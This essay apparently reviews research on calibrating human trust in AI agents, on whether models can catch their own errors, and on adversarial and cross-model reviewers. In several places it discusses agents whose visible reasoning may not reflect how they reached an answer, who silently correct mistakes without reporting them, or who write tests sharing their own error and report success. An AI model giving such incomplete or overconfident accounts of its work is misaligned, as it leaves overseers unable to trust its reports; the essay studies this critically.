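# Self-critique, visible reasoning and the calibration of trust in AI agents

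## When is trust in an AI agent calibrated, and how is it measured?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps, often using tools, with limited human direction. Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a bug that makes an online shop charge some customers twice. A few minutes later the agent returns a patch (a proposed change to the program's code), a page of reasoning about where the second charge came from, and a note that it has checked its own work and found no problems. The programmer doesn't know this part of the code well, and reading the patch closely would take half an hour. They have the agent's reasoning and note, and must decide whether to accept the patch.

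The reasoning and the note both encourage the programmer to trust the patch. Whether the programmer should trust it depends on how often patches with this kind of reasoning and note are right, which the programmer can't see. Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with how likely the AI is to be right. Mehrotra, Centeio Jorge and colleagues (2024), in *Integrity-based Explanations for Fostering Appropriate Trust in AI Agents*, describe this as a match between how trustworthy a person believes a system is and how trustworthy it actually is, and they reserve the word "calibration" for the process of making the two match.

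The page of reasoning may be a reasoning trace, which is the text a model generates before its final answer, shown in full. It may be a reasoning summary, a shortened rewrite of the trace that many products show instead. Or it may be a post-hoc explanation, a justification that a model writes after the answer is fixed. The three can look similar on a screen, and a reader may take any of them as a record of how the agent arrived at the patch. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, think it is unsafe to assume this even of a full trace, because a trace need not reflect the computation that produced the answer. The assumption can be false for post-hoc explanations, as in their experiment, where DeepSeek R1 answered the problems and DeepSeek V3 wrote the explanations afterwards.

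The note about checking refers to self-review, in which a model checks its own answer. Much depends on the reviewer's instructions, and in adversarial review the reviewer is told to look for faults, not to confirm that the work is correct. A model can review its own answer adversarially, or a developer can assign the review to a model from a different family, which is called cross-model review. Reviewers also sometimes reject correct answers, which is called false rejection. A programmer who reads "Checked, no problems found" can't tell which kind of review took place or how many good patches the same reviewer would have rejected.

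### Saying and doing

If a researcher asked the programmer to rate the agent from 1 to 7, the rating would be stated trust. Accepting the patch is reliance, which means acting on the AI's answer. The two often go together, but someone with a deadline may accept a patch from an agent they distrust. Mehrotra and colleagues call it inconsistency when people choose to rely on the party they trust less. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on AI-assisted decisions, points out that people can also report high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them. So if a survey finds that users like an agent better once they see its reasoning, that is very little evidence about whether they would have stopped a bad patch.

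Overreliance means accepting an AI answer that is wrong. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) stresses that overreliance is an action, not a feeling, and gives the example of a programmer who accepts generated code containing a security hole despite knowing enough to reject it. The opposite failure, underreliance, means rejecting an answer that is right. For example, the programmer might reject a good fix and lose time as a result.

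People seem more likely to reject correct AI advice than to accept wrong advice. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, pooled ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions, on matters from skin cancer to deepfake videos, where the AI gave a prediction as advice. When the advice contradicted their own judgement, people adopted it only 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found a similar pattern in teams answering questions with help from two AI systems. The teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities for help, and the AI misled them on 1.7% of the occasions when they had started out correct. But that second figure passed 10% when both AIs gave the same wrong answer, so overreliance seems to depend a good deal on what people see.

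### The two rates that matter

Nearly everything one wants to know can be worked out from two numbers. P(accept given right) is the share of right answers that people accept. P(accept given wrong) is the share of wrong answers that people accept. Palod and colleagues report the same pair under the names "correct judgment" and "misjudgment". From them follow:

- overreliance rate = P(accept given wrong)
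- underreliance rate = 1 − P(accept given right)
- catch rate = 1 − P(accept given wrong)
- discrimination = P(accept given right) − P(accept given wrong)

The catch rate is the share of wrong answers that a person rejects or corrects. Discrimination is the percentage of right answers the person accepts minus the percentage of wrong answers they accept. Someone who accepts everything, rejects everything or flips a coin scores zero. Someone who accepts every right answer and no wrong ones scores 100 points.

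Many studies also report judgement accuracy, the share of all answers, right and wrong together, that people judge correctly. If p is the share of the AI's answers that are right, then

accuracy = p × P(accept given right) + (1 − p) × catch rate.

Because the formula includes p, it mixes what people do with how good the AI is. An example with invented numbers shows how far this can mislead. Without visible reasoning, people accept 70% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones. With it, they accept 85% of right answers and 65% of wrong ones. Discrimination, the gap between the two acceptance rates, is 20 points in both cases, but the catch rate, the share of wrong answers people reject, falls from 50% to 35%.

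| Share of AI answers that are right (invented example) | Judgement accuracy without reasoning | Judgement accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 68% | 80% |
| 50% | 60% | 60% |
| 30% | 56% | 50% |

The same people, behaving in the same way, look much better with the reasoning in the top row and worse in the bottom one. The reasoning only made them say yes 15 points more often, whether the AI was right or wrong, which raises accuracy when the AI is usually right and lowers it when the AI is usually wrong. If p is the share of cases in which the AI is right, accuracy changes by 15 × (2p − 1) points, which is zero at p = 0.5.

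The top row is the worrying one, because a reader who saw only 68% and 80% would conclude that the reasoning helped people judge. Per 1,000 answers, 900 of them right, people with the reasoning wrongly reject 135 instead of 270, but wrongly accept 65 instead of 50. That may be acceptable unless a wrong acceptance does more than nine times as much harm as a wrong rejection, which it might well do for a patch that touches customers' money.

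In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) ran experiments with 1,626 users on three tasks and found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's advice whether or not it was right. But on one task, judging book reviews, explaining the AI's chosen answer helped people when the AI was wrong.

Overall accuracy can rise even as accuracy falls on the questions a model gets wrong. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) had 416 people answer questions typical of AI oversight, such as whether an agent's plan is unsafe, and scored the most common answer among three raters. When a model helped by splitting the question into parts and filling in many of them, accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5%, but on the questions that the model alone got wrong, accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. With a second kind of help,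 a list of candidate answers with reasons, overall accuracy was nearly unchanged at 61.7%, but accuracy on the questions the model got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. The comparison is observational, so the help may not explain the whole drop. The raters also gave their own answers instead of accepting or rejecting the model's, so these figures are related to the catch rate but don't measure it directly.

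### Other measures in use

Decision accuracy is still the most common measure, and Raees and Papangelis found it in 16 of their 22 studies. Eight studies reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often people switched to its answer. Neither measure separates correct advice from incorrect advice, so researchers can't use either one to distinguish calibrated trust from a general tendency to accept what the AI says.

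Palod and colleagues also measure false trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong. It resembles the overreliance rate but has a different denominator and varies with p. In the invented example, it goes from 42% to 43% when the AI is right half the time, and from 7.4% to 7.8% when the AI is right 90% of the time. It can be used to compare two displays in the same experiment, but comparing it between experiments with different AIs is close to meaningless.

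Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for tasks like spotting a faint signal in noise, offers a more formal split. Berger and colleagues treat accepting right advice as a hit and accepting wrong advice as a false alarm, and compute two quantities from the rates of each. Sensitivity (d′) is the ability to tell right advice from wrong. The criterion (c) is the general tendency to accept or reject advice, and a negative c means a tendency to accept. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues for reporting both, because two designs can produce equal accuracy even when one of them makes people require less evidence before they agree.

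In the invented example, c falls from about −0.26 to −0.71, as expected, but d′ also rises, from about 0.52 to 0.65, although the gap in percentage points hasn't changed. This happens because d′ gives more weight to changes near the ends of the scale, so a rise from 70% to 85% counts for more than one from 50% to 65%. The difference in percentage points is easier to read off a published table and assumes less about how people decide. A claim that discrimination improved by two or three points may not hold under a different measure, and readers probably shouldn't rely on it much.

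These measures require a clear decision to accept or reject the AI's answer. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, so researchers could tell whether someone had adopted the AI's answer or already agreed with it. Programmers seldom write their own patch before reading the agent's, and they may keep two of its three changes and rewrite the third. Ibrahim and colleagues think accept-or-reject measures don't work for tasks like this, and suggest recording how much of the output remains in the final version and whether the person did anything to verify it. Even when a programmer clearly rejects a faulty patch, the bug remains, so the rejection means less than it does in a two-option quiz, where rejecting the wrong answer leaves the right one.

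### Why experiments make the AI wrong half the time

Palod and colleagues gave each participant eight hard exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, four with a right AI answer and four with a wrong one. They say they used an even split because, if the AI were nearly perfect, people who trust every answer would be right most of the time and every display would look good.

With 25 people per display and an even split of right and wrong answers, the design yields 100 judgements of wrong answers for each display. If the AI had been right 95% of the time, there would have been about ten, far too few to estimate a catch rate. The even split also prevents a display from raising accuracy just by making people say yes more often, as the middle row of the table shows, because at p = 0.5 accuracy equals 50% plus half of discrimination.

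There is decent evidence that acceptance rates change as errors become rare, so the two rates from an experiment in which the agent is right half the time may not apply to an agent that is right 95% of the time. Putting those rates into the accuracy formula with p = 0.95 could therefore give the wrong result.

Some of the evidence comes from studies of human perception that didn't involve AI advice. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary screening work. With these included, about 1% of cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. When six of them later read the same 100 cases in one sitting, where half had cancer, they missed 12%. Rarity wasn't the only difference, since the second reading was a laboratory session rather than real work, but one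 would expect radiologists to take more care with real patients.

In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024) had about 200 people search images for a letter T among similar shapes. A simulated AI drew a box around what it had supposedly found, and was correct on 50% to 95% of the images, depending on the version. People's overall accuracy rose with the AI's. But when the AI boxed a wrong letter, an error people could see by looking inside the box, they caught nearly all of these errors with the 50% AI and significantly fewer with the 95% one. Each person saw only two such errors at 95%, and a larger follow-up at 70%, 80% and 90% found a downward trend that was not significant. The effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

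Effort may be part of the mechanism. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 resumes and gave some of them AI recommendations of varying quality. According to the abstract at the Innovation Growth Lab, recruiters with the better AI judged applications less accurately than those with the worse AI, who spent more time and effort on them.

The errors may also change. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that as systems improve, their remaining mistakes become harder to detect because the surrounding output looks more convincing. If half the answers in a test are wrong, many of them may be errors that a stronger agent would never make. Both considerations suggest that a catch rate from such a test is too high for an agent that seldom errs. Only an experiment in which bad patches are rare can show how much too high it is, and whether a page of reasoning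 makes those patches easier or harder to catch.

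## Can an AI agent find the mistakes in its own work?

The programmer with the double-charge bug also has the agent's note that it checked the patch and found no problems. Suppose the patch is wrong. It prevents a second charge when a customer clicks the button twice, but the shop still charges twice when the payment service answers slowly and the program resends the request. To correct the patch through self-review, the agent has to notice that something is wrong, find the mistake (here, the assumption that every second charge comes from a second click) and fix it without breaking the rest. An agent can be good at one of these steps and bad at the others.

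Self-review can also do harm, because a reviewer may reject correct work and then "fix" it. If p is the share of first answers that are right, then

change in accuracy = (1 − p) × share of wrong answers fixed − p × share of right answers broken.

When a more accurate agent reviews its work, it has fewer wrong answers to fix and more right ones it could make wrong. If 90% of its answers are right, reviewing raises its accuracy only if it fixes wrong answers at more than nine times the rate at which it changes right ones to wrong ones.

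### Noticing, locating and repairing

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) tested noticing and repairing errors separately in three older models, using 500 grade-school maths problems. GPT-3.5 recognised 81.5% of its wrong solutions as wrong when asked whether they were correct, but reached the right answer in only 26.8% of cases when asked to check and correct them. Claude 3 Haiku recognised only 10.1% of its errors but corrected 29.1%. This is possible because the two requests were separate, and a model that works through a problem again can reach the right answer without having judged its first attempt wrong. The 81.5% may overstate GPT-3.5's ability to notice errors, since Li asked for verdicts only on wrong solutions and a model that called everything wrong would have scored 100%.

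The best evidence on whether models can locate their own errors comes from Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*. They had eight openly available models write out their reasoning one step at a time. When an answer was wrong, the model had to identify the first faulty step. The system then deleted that step and everything after it, and the model continued from there. The new attempt succeeded 2.7 times as often when the model had picked the first error or an earlier step as when it had picked a later step, which left the error in place. Some of this difference may come from the difficulty of the problems, since on easy problems models are probably better both at finding the error and at getting the answer right the second time.

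In another version, the models also had to decide for themselves whether an answer needed correcting. Across all their checks, they flagged 75.7% of wrong answers and left 74.9% of right ones alone. But they fixed only 10.8% of the initially wrong answers and broke 3.9% of the initially right ones. So most of the failures to correct an error came after the models had noticed it. By the formula above, the last two rates mean that review raises accuracy only if the model is initially right less than about 73% of the time. This threshold is rough because the rates pool models of very different ability.

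More rounds of review don't obviously help. As the rounds went on, the models flagged more of the wrong answers but became much worse at recognising right ones. I expect the procedure alone explains some of this, since an answer stays under review only if the model has already doubted it or just rewritten it.

### The experiments of 2023

Early results were encouraging. In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), a model wrote an answer, criticised it and rewrote it, for up to four rounds. Scores rose by about 20 points on average across seven tasks, with models up to GPT-4. Several of the tasks were matters of taste, such as making a reply more engaging, and judges scored these by picking the version they preferred. On maths problems, the gain was between 0 and 0.2 points. ChatGPT's feedback on its maths answers was "everything looks good" 94% of the time, although about a quarter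 of the answers were wrong. Even if all its objections were to wrong answers, it would have missed about three quarters of its errors.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found a reason for other researchers' better results on reasoning: their procedures used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising, so it could not change a right answer to a wrong one. With that help, GPT-4's accuracy on grade-school maths rose from 95.5% to 97.5%. Without it, accuracy fell to 91.5% after one round of review and 89.0% after two. GPT-4 answered only 200 questions, so the first drop represents just eight questions, but accuracy also fell in almost every other test. The largest drop was for GPT-3.5 on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round.

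Huang and colleagues also criticized one of the tasks in *Self-Refine*, which was to write a sentence containing a long list of given words. The request for feedback explained the task better than the original request had. When they put the full instructions into the original request, the model scored 81.8% on its first attempt, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1%.

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, asked whether self-correction fails because models can't find their mistakes or because they can't fix them. They collected 2,186 examples of step-by-step reasoning by Google's PaLM 2 on simple tasks such as sorting words, and marked the first mistake, if any, in each. GPT-4, the best of the five models tested, identified the right step, or correctly reported that there was no mistake, 52.9% of the time. People with no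 special training agreed with one another almost perfectly on the same task.

Tyen and colleagues then gave PaLM 2 the true location of the mistakes in its own reasoning and had it continue from just before them. Depending on the task, it corrected 18% to 44% of the wrong answers and made 0% to 11% of the right ones wrong. With a randomly chosen location, it corrected only 5% to 22% of the wrong answers. They concluded that models can repair errors but can't find them. The first claim seems a little generous, since most wrong answers stayed wrong even when the model was given the location. The net effect also depends on the model's initial accuracy. They calculated that the rates measured on one task would raise a model's accuracy from 50% to 68.6%, but would lower it from 99% to 92.8%.

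### Better at locating errors, at least other models' errors

Since then, developers have trained reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and often recheck their steps. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) gave several of these models the test by Tyen and colleagues. OpenAI's o3 located the first mistake in 64% to 92% of cases, depending on the task, compared with 17% to 62% for GPT-4. Training seems to matter more than size. Of two versions of the same 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the one trained to reason scored 50.8% on word sorting and the other 2.8%, though they scored nearly the same on some other tasks.

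This is progress, but o3 was checking the work of PaLM 2, a much weaker model. An agent that reviews its own patch has to catch mistakes it was inclined to make, and it may be just as likely to accept them the second time.

### The same mistake under a different label

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, suspected that the trouble lies partly in where a mistake appears. A chat model receives a conversation as one long text, with markers that label each part as a user's message, a tool result, a stored memory or the model's own earlier thought. The researchers kept a wrong claim byte-for-byte identical and changed only its label.

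In one experiment, researchers inserted a wrong claim, such as "5 × 16 = 96", into a model's reasoning on a problem as a new thought, then let the model continue for two turns. They kept only problems where the model failed to correct the claim. They then asked it to audit its reasoning and identify and correct any intermediate result that looked wrong. In the baseline, the claim appeared only among the model's thoughts. In the other versions, the model also saw a copy of it in a user message (with or without "Wait," in front), in a tool result, or in a block of memory. A second model judged whether the reply explicitly identified the claim as wrong. The experiment covered arithmetic and two kinds of logic puzzle, with 30 problems for each of 12 combinations of model and subject.

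In 10 of the 12 combinations, at least one outside label raised the rate of explicit correction significantly, and the best label raised it by 23 to 93 percentage points. Nine of the ten hold up after a correction for the number of comparisons. Here are a few of the arithmetic results:

| Model | Names the error in its own thought | Names it with the best outside label |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0% | 87% |
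| Qwen2.5-72B | 17% | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53% | 93% |

The copy seems to do more than point the model to the right spot. When the researchers put the second copy among Qwen2.5-72B's own thoughts, the rate rose by only 7 points, compared with 53 when they put it in memory. A general warning that its previous thoughts might contain errors didn't help either. With that warning, the same model named the error in 3% of cases, fewer than before.

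All these figures measure how often the models named the error, not how often they got the answer right. In the baseline, Qwen2.5-72B reached the right final answer in 77% of trials but named the error in only 17%. Llama-3.3-70B reached the right answer in 70% and named the error in none. Both often redid the sum correctly without mentioning the earlier mistake. The outside labels made no significant difference to final answers in either model. Llama's share of right answers dropped from 70% to 57% with the memory label, but with 30 problems that could be chance.

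So I read this as evidence about what models report, and only weak evidence about what they can work out. It still matters to the programmer, because an agent may work around a mistake without saying so and leave it in its page of reasoning. If the page admits no error, that is poor evidence that there was none. A model's fluent explanation of an error that someone else pointed out also doesn't show that the model could have noticed it. In a small case study by Lee (2026), *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, the model that most readily explained its mistakes as stereotyping had been the least accurate and most confident beforehand.

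The experiment has limits. The researchers supplied the wrong claim, so they knew which one to copy, while an agent at work would first have to find it. They also didn't test how often a model "corrects" a right claim when it appears under an outside label. They attribute the result to chat training, which they say teaches models to respond to what others write and gives them little practice in rejecting their own thoughts. That seems plausible to me, but they looked for a matching signal inside one model and found none.

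The gap may also be closing. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, named the error in all 57 of its trials, whatever the label. Qwen3-30B, also running in reasoning mode, named it in only 53% of baseline trials, so training a model to reason doesn't guarantee that it will find the error.

### Some tasks suit a second look

In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had five models answer questions, then review and revise their answers without any outside information. Pooled over the models, review raised scores on all six benchmarks, though the details make this less of a contradiction of Huang and colleagues than it seems.

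The largest gains came on SAT problems, where the model has to choose true or false for each variable so that a logical formula comes out true. Finding a solution is hard, but checking one only means putting the values in. Review removed about two thirds of the errors on average. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, checking an answer is about as hard as finding it. Stav and colleagues report changed answers as a share of all questions. Dividing by the number of answers that were wrong or right at first gives a clearer picture:

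| Model | SAT: wrong answers fixed | SAT: right answers broken | Exam: wrong answers fixed | Exam: right answers broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 50% | 6% | 10% | 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74% | 0% | 12% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 68% | 0.5% | 17% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 58% | 0.7% | 19% | 52% |

All four models scored higher on the exam after review, but only because they had so few right answers to lose. Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 11% to 13.5%, even though it changed about three quarters of its right answers to wrong ones. That looks much more like answering the questions again than checking the answers. The fifth model, Gemini Pro, started higher, changed 27% of its right answers to wrong ones, and gained about one point.

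The same pattern shows up within BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Two other models rated how easy it is to verify an answer on each task, and review tended to help more on tasks with answers that were easier to verify (a rank correlation of 0.65). The ratings depend on those models' judgment, but they fit with the SAT results. Where there was no clear right answer, asking a model to review its answer could lead it to change the answer without good reason. In the word game Codenames, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue about 99% of the time and scored slightly worse.

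I would most like to see a comparison with asking the model the same question several times. Huang and colleagues had copies of GPT-3.5 debate maths problems, which produced nine responses and 83.0% accuracy. A majority vote among nine separate answers reached 88.2%. Stav and colleagues didn't include such a comparison, so some of their gains may come from extra attempts rather than from the criticism.

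### Review in recent agents

Most of the models in these experiments are at least a generation behind the best ones. *SIRIS* (Hwang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, on an engineering decision. Each model had to choose the fastest of four designs for a system that serves a language model to users. It could read the code and output of a simulator that predicts how each design would perform, but the researchers had altered one of the simulator's calculations. In half of the problems, the altered simulator still recommended the right design, meaning the one the unaltered simulator would choose. In the other half, it recommended a wrong one.

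After the model chose, a second message asked it to review its choice and name any flaw in the simulator that mattered. Each model went through 58 problems three times, which makes 174 decisions:

| Model | Right at first | Corrected in review | Newly wrong after review | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 153 | 14 | 1 | 166 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 137 | 14 | 1 | 150 |
| Grok 4.7 | 102 | 23 | 9 | 116 |
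| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89 | 31 | 10 | 110 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 89 | 17 | 15 | 91 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 87 | 0 | 1 | 86 |

GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra both began by following the simulator almost every time. All of Sol's 31 corrections came from abandoning a bad recommendation, and all of its 10 new errors came from abandoning a good one. Review therefore made Sol more inclined to reject recommendations in general, but also better at choosing which to reject. Terra also became more inclined to reject them, but its 17 corrections and 15 new errors nearly cancel out. As with people, a change in how readily a model accepts recommendations is different from an improvement in telling good ones from bad. The two strongest models gained mostly by returning to good recommendations that they had wrongly abandoned at first.

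It isn't clear how much of this was reconsideration. During the review, the model could open files it had skipped earlier, and GPT-5.6 Sol had read the altered code in 4% of its first attempts but in 80% of conversations by the end. Much of its self-correction may therefore have come from reading code that it should have read at the start. When Hwang and colleagues told it to read the code before making its first choice, it finished with 119 right decisions instead of 110, although it also abandoned more of the good recommendations.

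Even when models found the flaw, they sometimes failed to work out what followed from it. About a quarter of the responses that correctly named the flaw still ended in the wrong choice. GPT-6 Astra named it in all 174 conversations but chose wrongly in eight, mostly by dropping a recommendation that the flaw hadn't affected.

### Why a test result is worth more than another reading

An agent that only rereads its patch has little to go on except the patch and the beliefs it held while writing it. If it thought all double charges came from double clicks, it will probably still think so. A test that makes the payment service answer slowly and then counts the charges doesn't depend on that belief. If the test fails, the agent learns that there is an error, gets a good idea of where to look, and can run the test again after the repair. If the test passes the first time, the agent has a reason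 to leave the patch alone, so it is less likely to revise a right answer needlessly. A search result can do the same for a factual claim if the source is reliable.

In experiments, models gained more from reviewing their work when an outside source told them which answers were wrong. GPT-4 did better after review when Huang and colleagues supplied correctness labels, and worse without them. Madaan and colleagues found gains of more than 5 points on maths when an outside source flagged the wrong answers, and almost none otherwise. Samanta and colleagues report a lift of 15% to 31% when their models were told that an answer was wrong. But the outside signal in these experiments drew on the correct answers, which makes it more reliable than any ordinary set of software tests. I would therefore treat the gains as an upper limit on what running tests could achieve with the same models and methods.

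*SIRIS* gives some idea of what happens with a less reliable tool. With no simulator, the models chose the right design 20% to 37% of the time, where random guessing would give 25%. They were right 90% to 100% of the time with a sound simulator and 49% to 95% with a flawed one. On the problems where the flawed simulator recommended a wrong design, Hwang and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra chose correctly 99% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash never did.

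A coding agent often writes its own tests, so a test can contain the same mistake as the code. If the agent believes that only double clicks cause duplicate charges, it may write a test that clicks twice, see one charge and report success. The programmer would learn much more from a list of the cases the agent tested than from a statement that it had checked its work, because the programmer might notice that slow payments were missing.

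## Does a fault-finding or independent reviewer catch more?

A developer who finds the note "checked, no problems found" too weak can make the review adversarial, or give it to a model from another family, which may not share the agent's assumption that every double charge comes from a double click. Developers often make both changes at once, and it is then hard to tell which one helped, so the most useful experiments test each one separately.

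### Telling the reviewer to look for faults

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) changed only the reviewer's instructions. They had GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempt 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of software repairs that on average touch 107 lines in about four files. A second agent running the same model then reviewed each patch. It could read and search the code but couldn't run it, and it ended by estimating the probability that the patch was correct. The adversarial instructions gave the reviewer the job of finding problems and required it to look for them before giving its estimate.

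One task came from Open Library, an online catalogue of books, where an identifier was missing from the search results. The agent's patch added the identifier to the list of fields that the program fetches. The ordinary reviewer saw a small, sensible change that matched the surrounding lines, and gave it an 85% chance of working. The adversarial reviewer traced the field further and found that the output code would still omit it. It gave the patch 25%, and the patch failed. The adversarial instruction helped less on another failed patch, which the ordinary reviewer gave 92%. The adversarial reviewer found some minor concerns and gave it 85%.

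Across all the tasks, reviewers given ordinary instructions were far too optimistic. GPT-5.2-Codex gave its patches an average 73% chance of being correct, but only 35% were. Adversarial instructions reduced the share of failing patches that reviewers rated at least 70% likely to be correct from 72% to 45%.

That apparent large gain in the catch rate could come from the reviewer becoming less confident about every patch, good or bad. To check, Kaddour and colleagues compared how far the estimates fell on correct patches with how far they fell on wrong ones.

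| Model | Patches that were correct | Average estimate, ordinary review | Average estimate, adversarial review | Fall on correct patches | Fall on wrong patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 61% | 11 points | 12 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 62% | 5 points | 18 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 47% | 8 points | 16 points |

With GPT-5.2-Codex, adversarial review lowered the estimated chances of success for good and bad patches by almost the same amount. A programmer could have got much the same effect by keeping the ordinary reviewer and raising the acceptance threshold from 70% to 82%. Rescaling the ordinary reviewer's estimates with a curve fitted to the known results cut the typical gap between stated and actual success from 42 percentage points to 1, while adversarial review cut it only to 30. The smaller gap is weak evidence for rescaling, though,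 because a reviewer that answered "35%" for every patch would also have had almost no gap, and it would have been useless for choosing which patches to read.

Gemini and Claude lowered their estimates more on wrong patches than on correct ones. For a random pair of one correct and one wrong patch, the chance that the reviewer gave the correct one the higher estimate rose from 55% to 64% for Claude and from 51% to 57% for Gemini, but fell from 58% to 55% for GPT. Guessing would give 50%. The gains could be luck, since there were only 22 to 35 correct patches per model. The difference between the drop on wrong patches and the drop on correct ones was not statistically significant for Claude or Gemini, although Claude's came fairly close.

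The gains look even smaller when compared with estimates made before anyone had attempted the task. Kaddour and colleagues had each model estimate its chances from the task description and the existing code. Those estimates ranked eventual successes above failures 62% of the time for GPT, 53% for Gemini and 64% for Claude. Adversarial reviewers did about as well as this with the finished patch in front of them, so they may have been judging mostly how hard the task was rather than finding faults in the patch. Adversarial review also cost more, at $0.52 a patch instead of $0.23.

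### What extra suspicion does to correct work

The reviewers in that experiment gave probabilities, which can fall by ten points without any consequence. Many review systems return a verdict instead, so extra suspicion makes them reject correct work.

*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) tested prompts that asked a model for a verdict on code, some of which also asked for an explanation and a corrected version. These additional requests seem to push a model toward finding faults, even though the prompts didn't order it to. On one set of short Python exercises, the longer prompts cut the number of buggy programs that GPT-4o accepted from 19 to 0, but raised the number of correct programs it rejected from 184 to 451.

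Newer models reject correct programs much less often. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) repeated the study with six recent models and found that, under the original scoring, they rejected supposedly correct programs about a third as often as the earlier models had. Farrag also found that the tests released with the Python exercises never ran, and that some of the "correct" programs were faulty. Of the programs that passed stricter tests, the models rejected 10.6% when they gave only a verdict and 16.0% when they also had to give an explanation and a fix. They accepted about 1% of the buggy programs either way.

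Even the stricter tests had missed defects. Farrag examined all 135 programs that were labelled correct but that at least one model had rejected under the longer prompt, and more than half were defective. The model had often identified the actual defect. After the labels were corrected, models falsely rejected 3.7% of correct programs when asked only for a verdict and 5.9% when also asked for an explanation and a fix. These rates may be slightly too low, because Farrag looked hardest at the programs that models had rejected and would have been less likely to notice a defect that every model had missed. Some of the other false-rejection rates in this field must also count correct rejections as errors because the answer key was wrong.

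How much a 5.9% false rejection rate matters depends on how much of the work is faulty, and the share of rejections that are mistaken rises as the agent improves. Suppose 10 programs in 100 have a bug. The reviewer will reject nearly all 10, plus about 5 of the 90 correct ones, so about two in three rejections are justified. If only 1 program in 100 has a bug, the reviewer will reject that one and about 6 correct ones. Six out of seven objections would then be mistaken, and someone reading them might reasonably stop.

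When the models rejected a program that was buggy, their proposed fix passed the tests 93% of the time. When they rejected a program that was still labelled correct after all the relabelling, 35 of their 121 fixes failed the tests or didn't run. An agent that applied every fix automatically would have broken a correct program in more than a quarter of these cases. All these programs were short, and the models found most of the bugs easily. The patches in SWE-bench Pro are far harder to judge, and a reviewer that catches 99% of bugs in a ten-line exercise may catch very few there.

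### A reviewer from another family

Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, changed the reviewer model and kept the instructions fixed. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, answered 100 olympiad mathematics problems and got 52 right. Tanveer gave all 100 solutions to three reviewers: Flash-Lite itself, gpt-oss-20b (a mid-sized open model from OpenAI) and Llama-3.1-8B, which could solve almost none of the problems. Each reviewer accepted or rejected each solution and wrote a criticism, without seeing the right answer. After a rejection, Flash-Lite read the criticism and revised its solution once.

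| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected, of 48 | Right answers rejected, of 52 | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers damaged | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash-Lite (self-review) | 41 | 18 | 9 | 3 | 58 |
| gpt-oss-20b (cross-model review) | 27 | 1 | 12 | 0 | 64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (weak reviewer) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 52 |

The final scores follow directly from the repairs and the damage:

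- self-review: 52 + 9 − 3 = 58
- cross-model review: 52 + 12 − 0 = 64

Self-review caught the most errors, 85% compared with 56% for the cross-model reviewer, but gained less from catching them. It also rejected 35% of the right answers, compared with 2% for the cross-model reviewer. In one case, Flash-Lite correctly answered 17 to a counting problem. When it reviewed its own answer, it called the argument flawed and cited an irrelevant theorem about circles. As the author, it then accepted the objection and changed the answer to 7.

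Only three right answers went wrong like this, because Flash-Lite kept its original answer after 15 of its 18 false rejections. If all 18 answers had become wrong, the final score would have been 52 + 9 − 18 = 43, well below the score with no review. A low damage rate can therefore mean either that the reviewer is good or that the model being reviewed rarely changes its answers. Rarely changing answers also leaves errors in place, and Flash-Lite kept 9 wrong answers that its reviewer had correctly rejected.

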